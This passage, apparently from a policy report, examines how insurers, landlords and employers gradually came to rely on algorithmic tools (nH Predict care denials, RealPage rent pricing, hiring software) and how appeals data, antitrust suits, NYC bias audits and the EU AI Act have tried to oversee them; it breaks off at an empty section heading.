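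| Wrong denials | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal | Successful appeals | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 | 2 of 9,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 18 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 18 of 9,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The success rate of appeals equals the error rate only in the last row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. In practice, people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, and a lawyer or nursing home is more likely to encourage them. But for the true error rate to be as low as 10%, wrongly denied patients would have to be 81 times as likely to appeal as the others. The reversals are still a warning sign, but no one can tell from 20 self-selected cases how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

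Appeals don't always produce the right answer either. An insurer may reverse a denial because a nursing home has sent a missing record, and the denial may have been reasonable without that record. Wrong denials can also be upheld on appeal. UnitedHealth's insurance business stopped paying for a woman with a broken leg about 17 days into her stay, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. She lost two appeals before a judge ordered the insurer to pay.

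Better data exist for admissions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report from the US health department's inspector general, examined skilled nursing requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of all their denials, and nobody knows how many of the denials that were not appealed would also have been reversed. Among appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, the reversal rate was 97%. By comparison, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. This makes the 95% harder to explain as the normal result of appeals.

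Estimating an error rate properly requires examining denials whether or not the patient appealed. The inspector general did this with a sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, so it isn't nH Predict's error rate. When STAT investigated in 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world performance.

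### Who could see the pattern

Patients and coordinators see too few cases to compare denial rates between years or insurers. A patient sees only their own denial, and sometimes not the prediction. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told STAT that she often found nH Predict's report only after filing a legal complaint, though naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings. Coordinators see enough patients to notice that people are leaving care too early. One told STAT of handling 27 patients in one week and 40 in another.

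Nursing homes and patients' lawyers could see more because they dealt with many patients of the same insurer. Huberty had noticed that her Medicare Advantage clients rarely stayed more than 14 days before the denials began. A nursing home operator, not a patient or a regulator, alerted STAT to the story. But the nursing homes and lawyers still saw only the patients who came to them.

UnitedHealth could see the total numbers of denials and reversals. In January 2023, an internal working group noted a high rate of appeals and reversals for care after a hospital stay, and discussed using machine learning to identify the cases patients were likely to appeal. An email described the aim as making the right decision earlier, but the Senate subcommittee suspected that the company cared mainly about the denials people would challenge. An insurer has little financial reason to look for wrong denials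 that go unchallenged, because they save it money.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs Medicare, could have seen the pattern in admissions if it had asked insurers for separate denial figures for each kind of care. Instead, it collected a single total from each insurer. UnitedHealth's overall denial rate went from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, while its rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled. The single total hid this increase from CMS and would have hidden a sudden jump of the same size just as easily, so the gradual pace wasn't the reason CMS missed it.

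STAT's first article appeared about three years and eight months after naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans, and the Senate's figures appeared after more than five years. Nobody outside the companies yet has comparable figures for decisions to end a stay, the main subject of the lawsuit. In 2026 two senators asked UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS for those figures, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. They also asked how often patients who won an appeal soon received another notice ending their coverage. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, received three such notices in under two weeks in 2022. His wife won the first two appeals and lost the third.

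### What the rules require of human review

Since January 2024, CMS has required Medicare Advantage insurers to cover care after a hospital stay whenever a patient meets traditional Medicare's criteria for that care setting. In February 2024, CMS added that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will stay, but the insurer must base its decision on the individual's circumstances. A California law in force since January 2025 bans coverage decisions based solely on AI, and other states have passed or considered similar rules.

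These rules might not change much at UnitedHealth, which says that physicians already made every denial. The harder problem is that a physician may make the final decision but still be influenced by the projection, or may see a case only because of it. The Senate subcommittee criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should prevent this. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools, and that CMS collect denial rates for each kind of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply.

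There is little evidence so far that the federal rules have worked. The HHS inspector general found that five months after the January 2024 rules took effect, naviHealth was denying 14% of skilled nursing requests, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Humana's denial rate had risen from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5%. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the rules, or whether insurers improved later. The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests and find out why insurers reverse so many denials. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on skilled nursing care.

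An insurer could measure the tool's influence by not using it for a random sample of patients and checking whether the insurer then paid for longer stays. CMS could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of each insurer's denials every year, as the inspector general did for 2019.

CMS is now testing a similar tool of its own. Since January 2026 it has used AI to help review certain treatments in traditional Medicare in six states, and it says licensed clinicians decide every refusal. In March the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the agency for records of how the system performs, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

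## Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords

A landlord who used RealPage's pricing software could not have learned from its own leases whether the software was harming tenants, because the alleged harm came from many landlords using the same software. UnitedHealth, by contrast, could find its rising denial rate in its own records.

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents for large apartment buildings. The software is much older than today's language models; the landlord Camden was using a version called YieldStar in 2006. YieldStar's successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), dates from 2020 and uses machine learning to predict supply and demand. The case is still relevant because landlords gave the software more influence in small steps while their staff kept the right to overrule it, and because they have used it long enough for economists and courts to examine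 the results.

### How the software arrives at a rent

The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the most detailed public account, a complaint that quotes many company documents. The complaint gives one side's allegations, and RealPage denies breaking the law.

Landlords who used YieldStar or AIRM sent RealPage private data every night. The data included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. Buildings that used the two products had about 3 million apartments, and RealPage's other software supplied similar data on more than 16 million. The company also made over 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies.

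The software then worked out a rent for each type of apartment:

1. It chose a group of nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents.
2. It used their leases to calculate a lowest and a highest market rent. It could recommend a rent above the highest, but never one below the lowest.
3. It compared the number of leases the building had signed with a forecast, and recommended a new rent if the two didn't match. It could also recommend an increase because competitors' rents had risen, even if the building was filling as planned.
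4. It estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, and used this to decide the size of the change.

Suppose five similar buildings charge rents between $1,800 and $2,100, and all use the software. When demand falls, a landlord with empty apartments might normally undercut the others by charging $1,750. The software would not recommend that price to any of them, so a landlord could charge it only by rejecting the recommendation.

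Once the manager had set a rent for each type of apartment, the software adjusted it for individual apartments and lease lengths. If a setting that RealPage strongly recommended was on, this adjustment used data on competitors' future vacancies. Competitors' data could therefore affect rents even if the manager had rejected every rent the software suggested.

### Accepting the recommendation

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rents, keep the previous day's or enter different ones. The manager could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to give a specific business reason for each one they rejected. A RealPage adviser usually read the reasons, and an adviser who disagreed took the matter to the manager's boss. Some of naviHealth's care coordinators said they felt similar pressure to follow its projections.

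RealPage also offered an auto-accept feature, which approved any change within set limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week. According to the Department of Justice, internal training material described a plan to build trust until clients would let the feature accept every recommendation. RealPage taught its advisers to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept turn it on with limits of 0%, so that it would accept nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. RealPage allegedly planned for landlords to give up human review gradually, which can also happen through habit alone.

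The complaint's figures on acceptance depend heavily on the definition:

| Gap between final and recommended rent | Share of rents | Range if the software recommended $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% | $1,980–$2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950–$2,050 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900–$2,100 |

Former RealPage employees told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of recommendations.

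None of these figures measures the software's influence well. A manager who ignored the software and left the rent unchanged would often be within 5% of the recommendation, because rents probably don't change much from one day to the next. But suppose a manager would have charged $1,950, sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,050. RealPage counted a rent as accepted only if it was within 1% of the recommendation, so it would have counted this one as rejected, even though the software had raised the rent by $100.

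### Why no single rent looks wrong

Early in the pandemic, a Boston landlord that used RealPage's software told Kaylee Hutchinson that her rent was going up, although people were leaving the city. Staff insisted the market rate was 6.5% above what she paid. A few weeks later she saw an empty apartment in the same building advertised for less. She told ProPublica she had wondered whether an algorithm was behind the staff's inflexibility, but she couldn't have confirmed that from her own rent.

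People usually judge whether a rent is fair by comparing it with rents nearby, but that comparison is much less useful if the nearby buildings use the same pricing software. In one Seattle ZIP code, ProPublica found that ten companies managed 70% of the apartments in buildings with five or more units, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings. A tenant who shopped around there might have concluded that a high rent was the market price. The landlord would have seen the increase in revenue it bought the software to get.

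ProPublica also compared two buildings in that neighbourhood. At Fountain Court, whose owner had said in 2008 that it was introducing YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, compared with 33% at similar downtown buildings. One tenant there faced a 33% increase in one year. At the Humphrey, which didn't use such software, a tenant's rent rose 3.9%. But the Humphrey is a small building from 1923 whose manager prefers to keep her tenants, so the software may not explain the difference.

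Comparing rents across thousands of buildings is better, but it can still mislead. Even without coordinating, landlords who use the software might charge more in a boom because they notice rising demand sooner. The comparison can also understate the harm if landlords who don't use the software raise their rents in response. One YieldStar client told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25% in eleven months and had brought competitors' rents up too.

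### RealPage's defence

RealPage told ProPublica that its software gives more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents, and that it uses competitors' data only in aggregate. It argued that the software reduces the risk of collusion, because landlords who set rents by hand typically phone their competitors to ask what they charge. It also said the software lowers rents when demand falls. Camden's chief executive blamed high rents on a shortage of housing, and compared adopting the software to replacing a typewriter with a computer.

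Some of this is plausible. The Justice Department's complaint describes landlords swapping information by phone and in shared documents. But it also quotes a 2018 training document for a different RealPage product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in which RealPage told clients it couldn't automatically update competitors' rents for them because that might count as illegal price collusion. The department alleges that YieldStar and AIRM did essentially that.

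### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to distinguish better pricing from coordination among landlords. They used rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas, with 37,216 buildings in the data by the final year. They had to work out who used pricing software by looking through archived conference surveys, press releases and social media.

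They first compared users of the software with non-users in buildings of similar quality in the same area. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments. This supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to falling demand. It also fits poorly with the Justice Department's claim that the software resists rent cuts, although most of the department's examples are from later years. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Either faster pricing or coordination could explain this.

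Calder-Wang and Kim then found that users' rents were higher and their occupancy was lower where more buildings in the neighbourhood used the same software. If the software only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of neighbouring buildings using a different company's software made no statistically significant difference. These results suggest coordination, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern.

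The researchers' final test used a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They tested whether rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by users of the same software maximising their combined profit. Combined profit was the better explanation, both for YieldStar users and for LRO users before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. For the two groups together after the purchase, the result was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rents in 2019. They put the total for 4.2 million apartments at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments is about $1.3 billion.

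That is a lot of money in total, but a tenant would struggle to notice the extra $25. Rents nearly doubled in some cities in the decade before the pandemic. If a tenant's rent rose from $1,000 to $2,000, the $25 would be one-fortieth of the increase. RealPage's supporters are therefore probably right that the software isn't the main cause of high rents, even if it did raise them.

The result for LRO is surprising because LRO didn't use RealPage's pool of private data. Landlords typed in competitors' rents themselves, often from public websites. Perhaps shared software can raise rents without private data, or perhaps the test detects something other than coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, so they couldn't show how any coordination happened.

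In 2024 the White House published a larger estimate, $3.8 billion for 2023, as Williams (2025) reported in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains part of the method. The council's economists used two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 4.79% of its demand, but if every building does so, demand falls by 1.93%. The more apartments in a market use the software, the closer the economists set the figure to 1.93%.

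We can see what this implies with a standard formula for the most profitable price:

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

Here e is the percentage of demand lost when the price rises by 1%. For a landlord acting alone, e is 4.79 and the most profitable price is about 1.26 times cost. If a quarter of apartments use the software, e falls to about 4.08 and the most profitable price rises to about 1.33 times cost, roughly 5% higher than for a landlord acting alone. This calculation assumes that landlords who use the software coordinate, so it can't show that they do. The White House estimate also relies on Calder-Wang and Kim's figures, so it doesn't independently confirm their estimate.

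Other economists question how much landlords could gain from coordination. An article from PYMNTS describes a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol in which nearly full buildings compete weakly because they can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. Their landlords therefore gain little by coordinating, which could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is fairly small. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, says that shared information can change rents even when every landlord acts independently. If so, a rent increase after landlords pool their data doesn't prove that they colluded.

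### Petrol stations and simulated sellers

Similar evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in 2024. They didn't know which stations used pricing algorithms, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary, prices rose after adoption where two stations competed, but not where a station had no local rival. If the algorithms were only better at finding the most profitable price, one would expect prices to rise in both places.

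Sellers may not need to share software or data to keep prices high. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated markets in which separate programs set prices by trying different ones and learning which earned the most. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too before prices gradually recovered, so undercutting was unprofitable.

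It isn't clear how often separate pricing programs learn to keep prices high outside simulations. Kühn and Tadelis, and separately Schwalbe, have argued that practical constraints may prevent it. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) adds that on online marketplaces the result could depend on the site's recommendation system, which affects which products buyers see and therefore what the pricing programs learn. But if separate programs can learn to keep prices high, a ban on sharing data won't be enough to stop them.

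### Who could have noticed

By 2011, landlords were using pricing software for about 15% of American apartments. By the end of 2019, the share was 34% in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, which mostly cover larger buildings. ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022, about 16 years after Camden introduced YieldStar. The alleged harm may have gone unnoticed for less time than that, since a few scattered users would have had little effect on rents. One trade group thought the software began to reach "critical mass" around 2016.

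Much of the evidence was already public. RealPage told landlords on its website that its YieldStar software could help them beat the market by 3% to 7%, and in a 2021 video one of its executives credited the software with helping to drive up rents. James Nelson, a retired bank examiner who moved to Seattle in 2018, searched online and found that many of the city's large apartment managers seemed to use pricing software, and he concluded that they weren't really competing.

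The Justice Department had an earlier chance to investigate in 2017, when it spent months reviewing RealPage's purchase of its main competitor, LRO, and allowed it. The department had already brought cases against airlines over shared pricing software, and one of YieldStar's main designers had worked on pricing at one of those airlines. A merger review is meant to determine whether a purchase will reduce competition, not whether the buyer's software already does, but the department could have demanded much of the relevant data.

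RealPage was in the best position to see the problem because it held data from thousands of buildings, but it had a commercial reason to treat higher rents as a success. Some landlords also saw the problem, including a potential client who told the company that using other subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

Gradual adoption helped economists find the harm but made the renters' legal case harder. Economists could compare landlords that used the software with those that hadn't yet adopted it, which would have been impossible if every landlord had started on the same day. In court, ordinary price-fixing is illegal even without proof that it harmed competition. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the renters' case declined to apply that rule, partly because landlords had joined at different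 times and hadn't fully delegated pricing to the algorithm, which people could still overrule. The renters therefore had to meet a more demanding standard.

### The lawsuits and what changed

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. The department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms, from the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), are:

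- RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with limited exceptions.
- It can train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Its software must be able to recommend rents below the market range by the same percentage as it can above it.
- Each landlord must set its own auto-accept limits, and RealPage can't require or reward acceptance.
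- A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years.

A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. According to Williams, the company said it had already made or planned the changes.

The settlement terms deal with the most serious allegations, but landlords can still let the software set their rents automatically. If the LRO result reflects real coordination, removing private data may not end it. The monitor will check RealPage's data, software features and meetings with landlords, but these checks won't show whether rents have fallen. To find that out, someone would have to repeat Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison using data from after the settlement.

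On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords, who deny wrongdoing. International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million will remain after legal fees and other approved deductions, but before administration costs. The payments will depend partly on estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% across markets. If all 4.2 million apartments had cost an extra $25 a month for the seven years the settlements cover, renters would have overpaid by about $9 billion. The 41 landlords account for only part of that, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue.

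The states are also still pursuing RealPage. Two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each agreed to pay the states $7 million (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company, LivCor*, 2026). RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). New York has passed a law against software that helps landlords fix rents, but a federal court has temporarily blocked part of it (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

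## Hiring software and the laws that require checks on it

The lawsuits over rent-setting software relied on antitrust laws much older than the software. Old laws apply to hiring software too, but New York City and the European Union have passed new laws that require companies to check it. These new laws are a good test of the claim that institutions fall behind when companies adopt AI.

The best-known version of this claim is the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Gradual adoption could make this worse, because nothing marks when the harm is clear enough to act on and the technology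 is still easy to change.

Employers can come to depend on hiring software in this way. Johns Hopkins, Maryland's largest private employer, chose the software company Workday to run its personnel, finance, supply chain and grants systems, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Replacing a supplier that does all this would be a major project. But Workday says not all its customers use its AI tools for hiring, so an employer may be able to drop one screening feature and keep the rest. That probably makes hiring software easier to change once it is in use than a power station.

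The lack of early evidence is the harder problem. A government can respond by making companies produce the evidence, as New York City tried to do.

### New York City's bias audits

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Enforcement began in July 2023, after two delays. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, for jobs based at a New York City office. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must at least test how the tool affects people of different sexes and races.

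The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If 39 women had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below that threshold.

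The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers don't have to do anything about a bad ratio, although they must still obey other laws against discrimination. The audit requirement also doesn't apply to a tool that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, since those people haven't applied for the job. And auditors don't have to test for discrimination by age or disability.

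### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say that a tool does this if the employer:

- relies only on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
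- or uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, their experience and a written test. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, although the two shortlists might be nearly identical. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that if a manager in practice gives the software the most weight, it isn't clear how anyone outside the company would find out.

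The company may not know either, because most recruiters don't assign percentages to what they read. An employer whose recruiters followed the software as closely as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could honestly believe that the software was only one factor among several. The employer could test this by hiding the software's recommendations from some recruiters. But if the test showed that recruiters were following the software, the law would require an audit, which gives the employer a reason not to run the test.

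### What employers published

In late 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
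| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool and others may have sent notices by email, which the law allows. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt. They drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer leading internships, so the findings are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

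When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. This is weak evidence against the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, since the company could evidently still hire without the software.

A year later, audits were still scarce. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applications, according to an industry report, but not all such software scores or ranks applicants.

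Employers have a good reason to keep a bad audit private. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published impact ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Employers withholding bad results would explain this gap, although the published audits could also come from unusually careful employers.

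Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit may report 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial categories and all 14 combinations of the two. Three of these ratios equal 1 by definition, because they belong to the most-selected group in each set. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3.5% chance of being below 0.8, about half of all audits would include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will reflect chance in small groups, so one low ratio isn't enough to show that a tool is biased.

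### What a good ratio can hide

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9, and another 20 applicants don't state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and their ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 advanced instead, the ratio would be about 1.08.

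The researchers did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the missing applicants almost certainly don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors who use the law's method can also miss bias among the highest-scoring applicants. For a tool that scores people, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and they are 30 men and 20 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.67.

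In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that changing the cut-off score could reverse which applicants the model appeared to favour. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants did, but white applicants got at least a 4 more often. The groups hardly differed at a cut-off of 3. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who reported only one cut-off could easily have given the wrong impression.

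An impact ratio also can't show whether a tool is biased or one group of applicants is better qualified. To separate the two, Gaebler and colleagues changed only the names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex in the applications. Eight language models generally gave women and non-white applicants moderately higher ratings than men and white applicants with the same qualifications. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. But an employer can still use the method, without knowing any real applicant's race or sex. Its main weakness is that it misses bias triggered by other details in the application, such as a gap in employment.

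Some published audits were of little use for other reasons. When an employer has too little real data, the law lets the auditor use test data, but the city set no standards for it. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores were random numbers. Employers can also pool their data, so the audit on a company's website may contain little information about that company's applicants. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

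### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one problem among 32 companies that had published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

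Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible violations, so some may turn out not to be violations. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could have found an employer that simply ignored the law.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software vendor's site, reports that the department relied mostly on complaints to find violations and received two in two years. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Relying on complaints would seem a sensible way to set priorities if many people were complaining about other things and almost nobody about hiring software.

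But the small number of complaints is weak evidence that violations are rare, because before complaining, an applicant must suspect that software screened them, know that the law exists, and have some reason to think the employer didn't follow it. Even the Cornell students, whom the researchers had trained to look for audits, often couldn't tell whether one existed. Complaints must also reach the right office. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and only three reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

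Suppose employers screen 100,000 applicants with tools that should have been audited but weren't. If 1% of the applicants suspect this, 2% of those know about the law and call the city, and a quarter of the calls reach the department, it will receive five complaints. If the first two percentages are half as large, it will receive about one. The number of complaints therefore depends as much on what applicants know as on how many employers break the law. Patients at least know when their insurer stops paying for their care, but even they seldom appealed, according to the complaint against UnitedHealth.

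The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. If complaints remain rare after it fixes the helpline, it still won't know whether employers are obeying the law.

The city acted early with Local Law 144, and researchers were documenting the law's weaknesses within five months of the start of enforcement. This history doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument about institutional pace, although the Comptroller took another two years to report that enforcement was failing. The lack of early knowledge still mattered, because the city wrote a definition that depends on how employers use a tool, which no one outside the companies could observe.

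Other lawmakers have since tried different approaches, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the software but doesn't require an audit. Courts judging a discrimination claim under that law can consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. This could give employers a reason to test, whereas in New York a test may only create evidence against them. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

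### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on human review than on published audits. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. Employers that use the tools must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

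The Act also mentions automation bias by name and addresses it more directly than most laws do. The tool must be supplied to the employer in a form that lets reviewers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, especially when it makes recommendations for people to act on.

European employers also have less room than New York's to decide that the law doesn't apply. The Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. But this exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. Software that ranks applicants would normally count as profiling, however much weight a recruiter gives the ranking.

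The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may not accomplish much, though. Experiments on people who check automated work suggest that training alone doesn't prevent the errors this bias causes. The Act doesn't specify what share of a tool's mistakes reviewers should catch, and it doesn't require employers to measure that share with deliberately seeded errors. An employer could train its recruiters, give them authority to overrule the software and document all this without learning whether they ever notice a bad recommendation.

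These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies might have spent heavily on compliance and then found that the standards required something else. Consumer and digital rights groups objected that people would go without protection for longer, and that companies had known the original deadline since 2024. They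 also worried that one delay would encourage companies to lobby for another.

The Commission's argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A developer may well need a standard to know how to test a tool's accuracy, but an employer doesn't need one to appoint a trained recruiter who can overrule the ranking. The EU could have kept the original date for the duty to appoint a reviewer. The extra 16 months will be more useful if the standards eventually include a way to measure whether human review works.

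The delay supports the argument about institutional pace more clearly than New York's experience does. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for hiring tools will not apply until more than six and a half years later. In the countries the OECD tracks, the share of firms using AI more than doubled in the two years to 2025.

In the meantime, EU data protection law gives European applicants some protection by restricting important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer might try to avoid this restriction by having a person click to approve each decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score for job applicants.

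### Should laws rely on human oversight?

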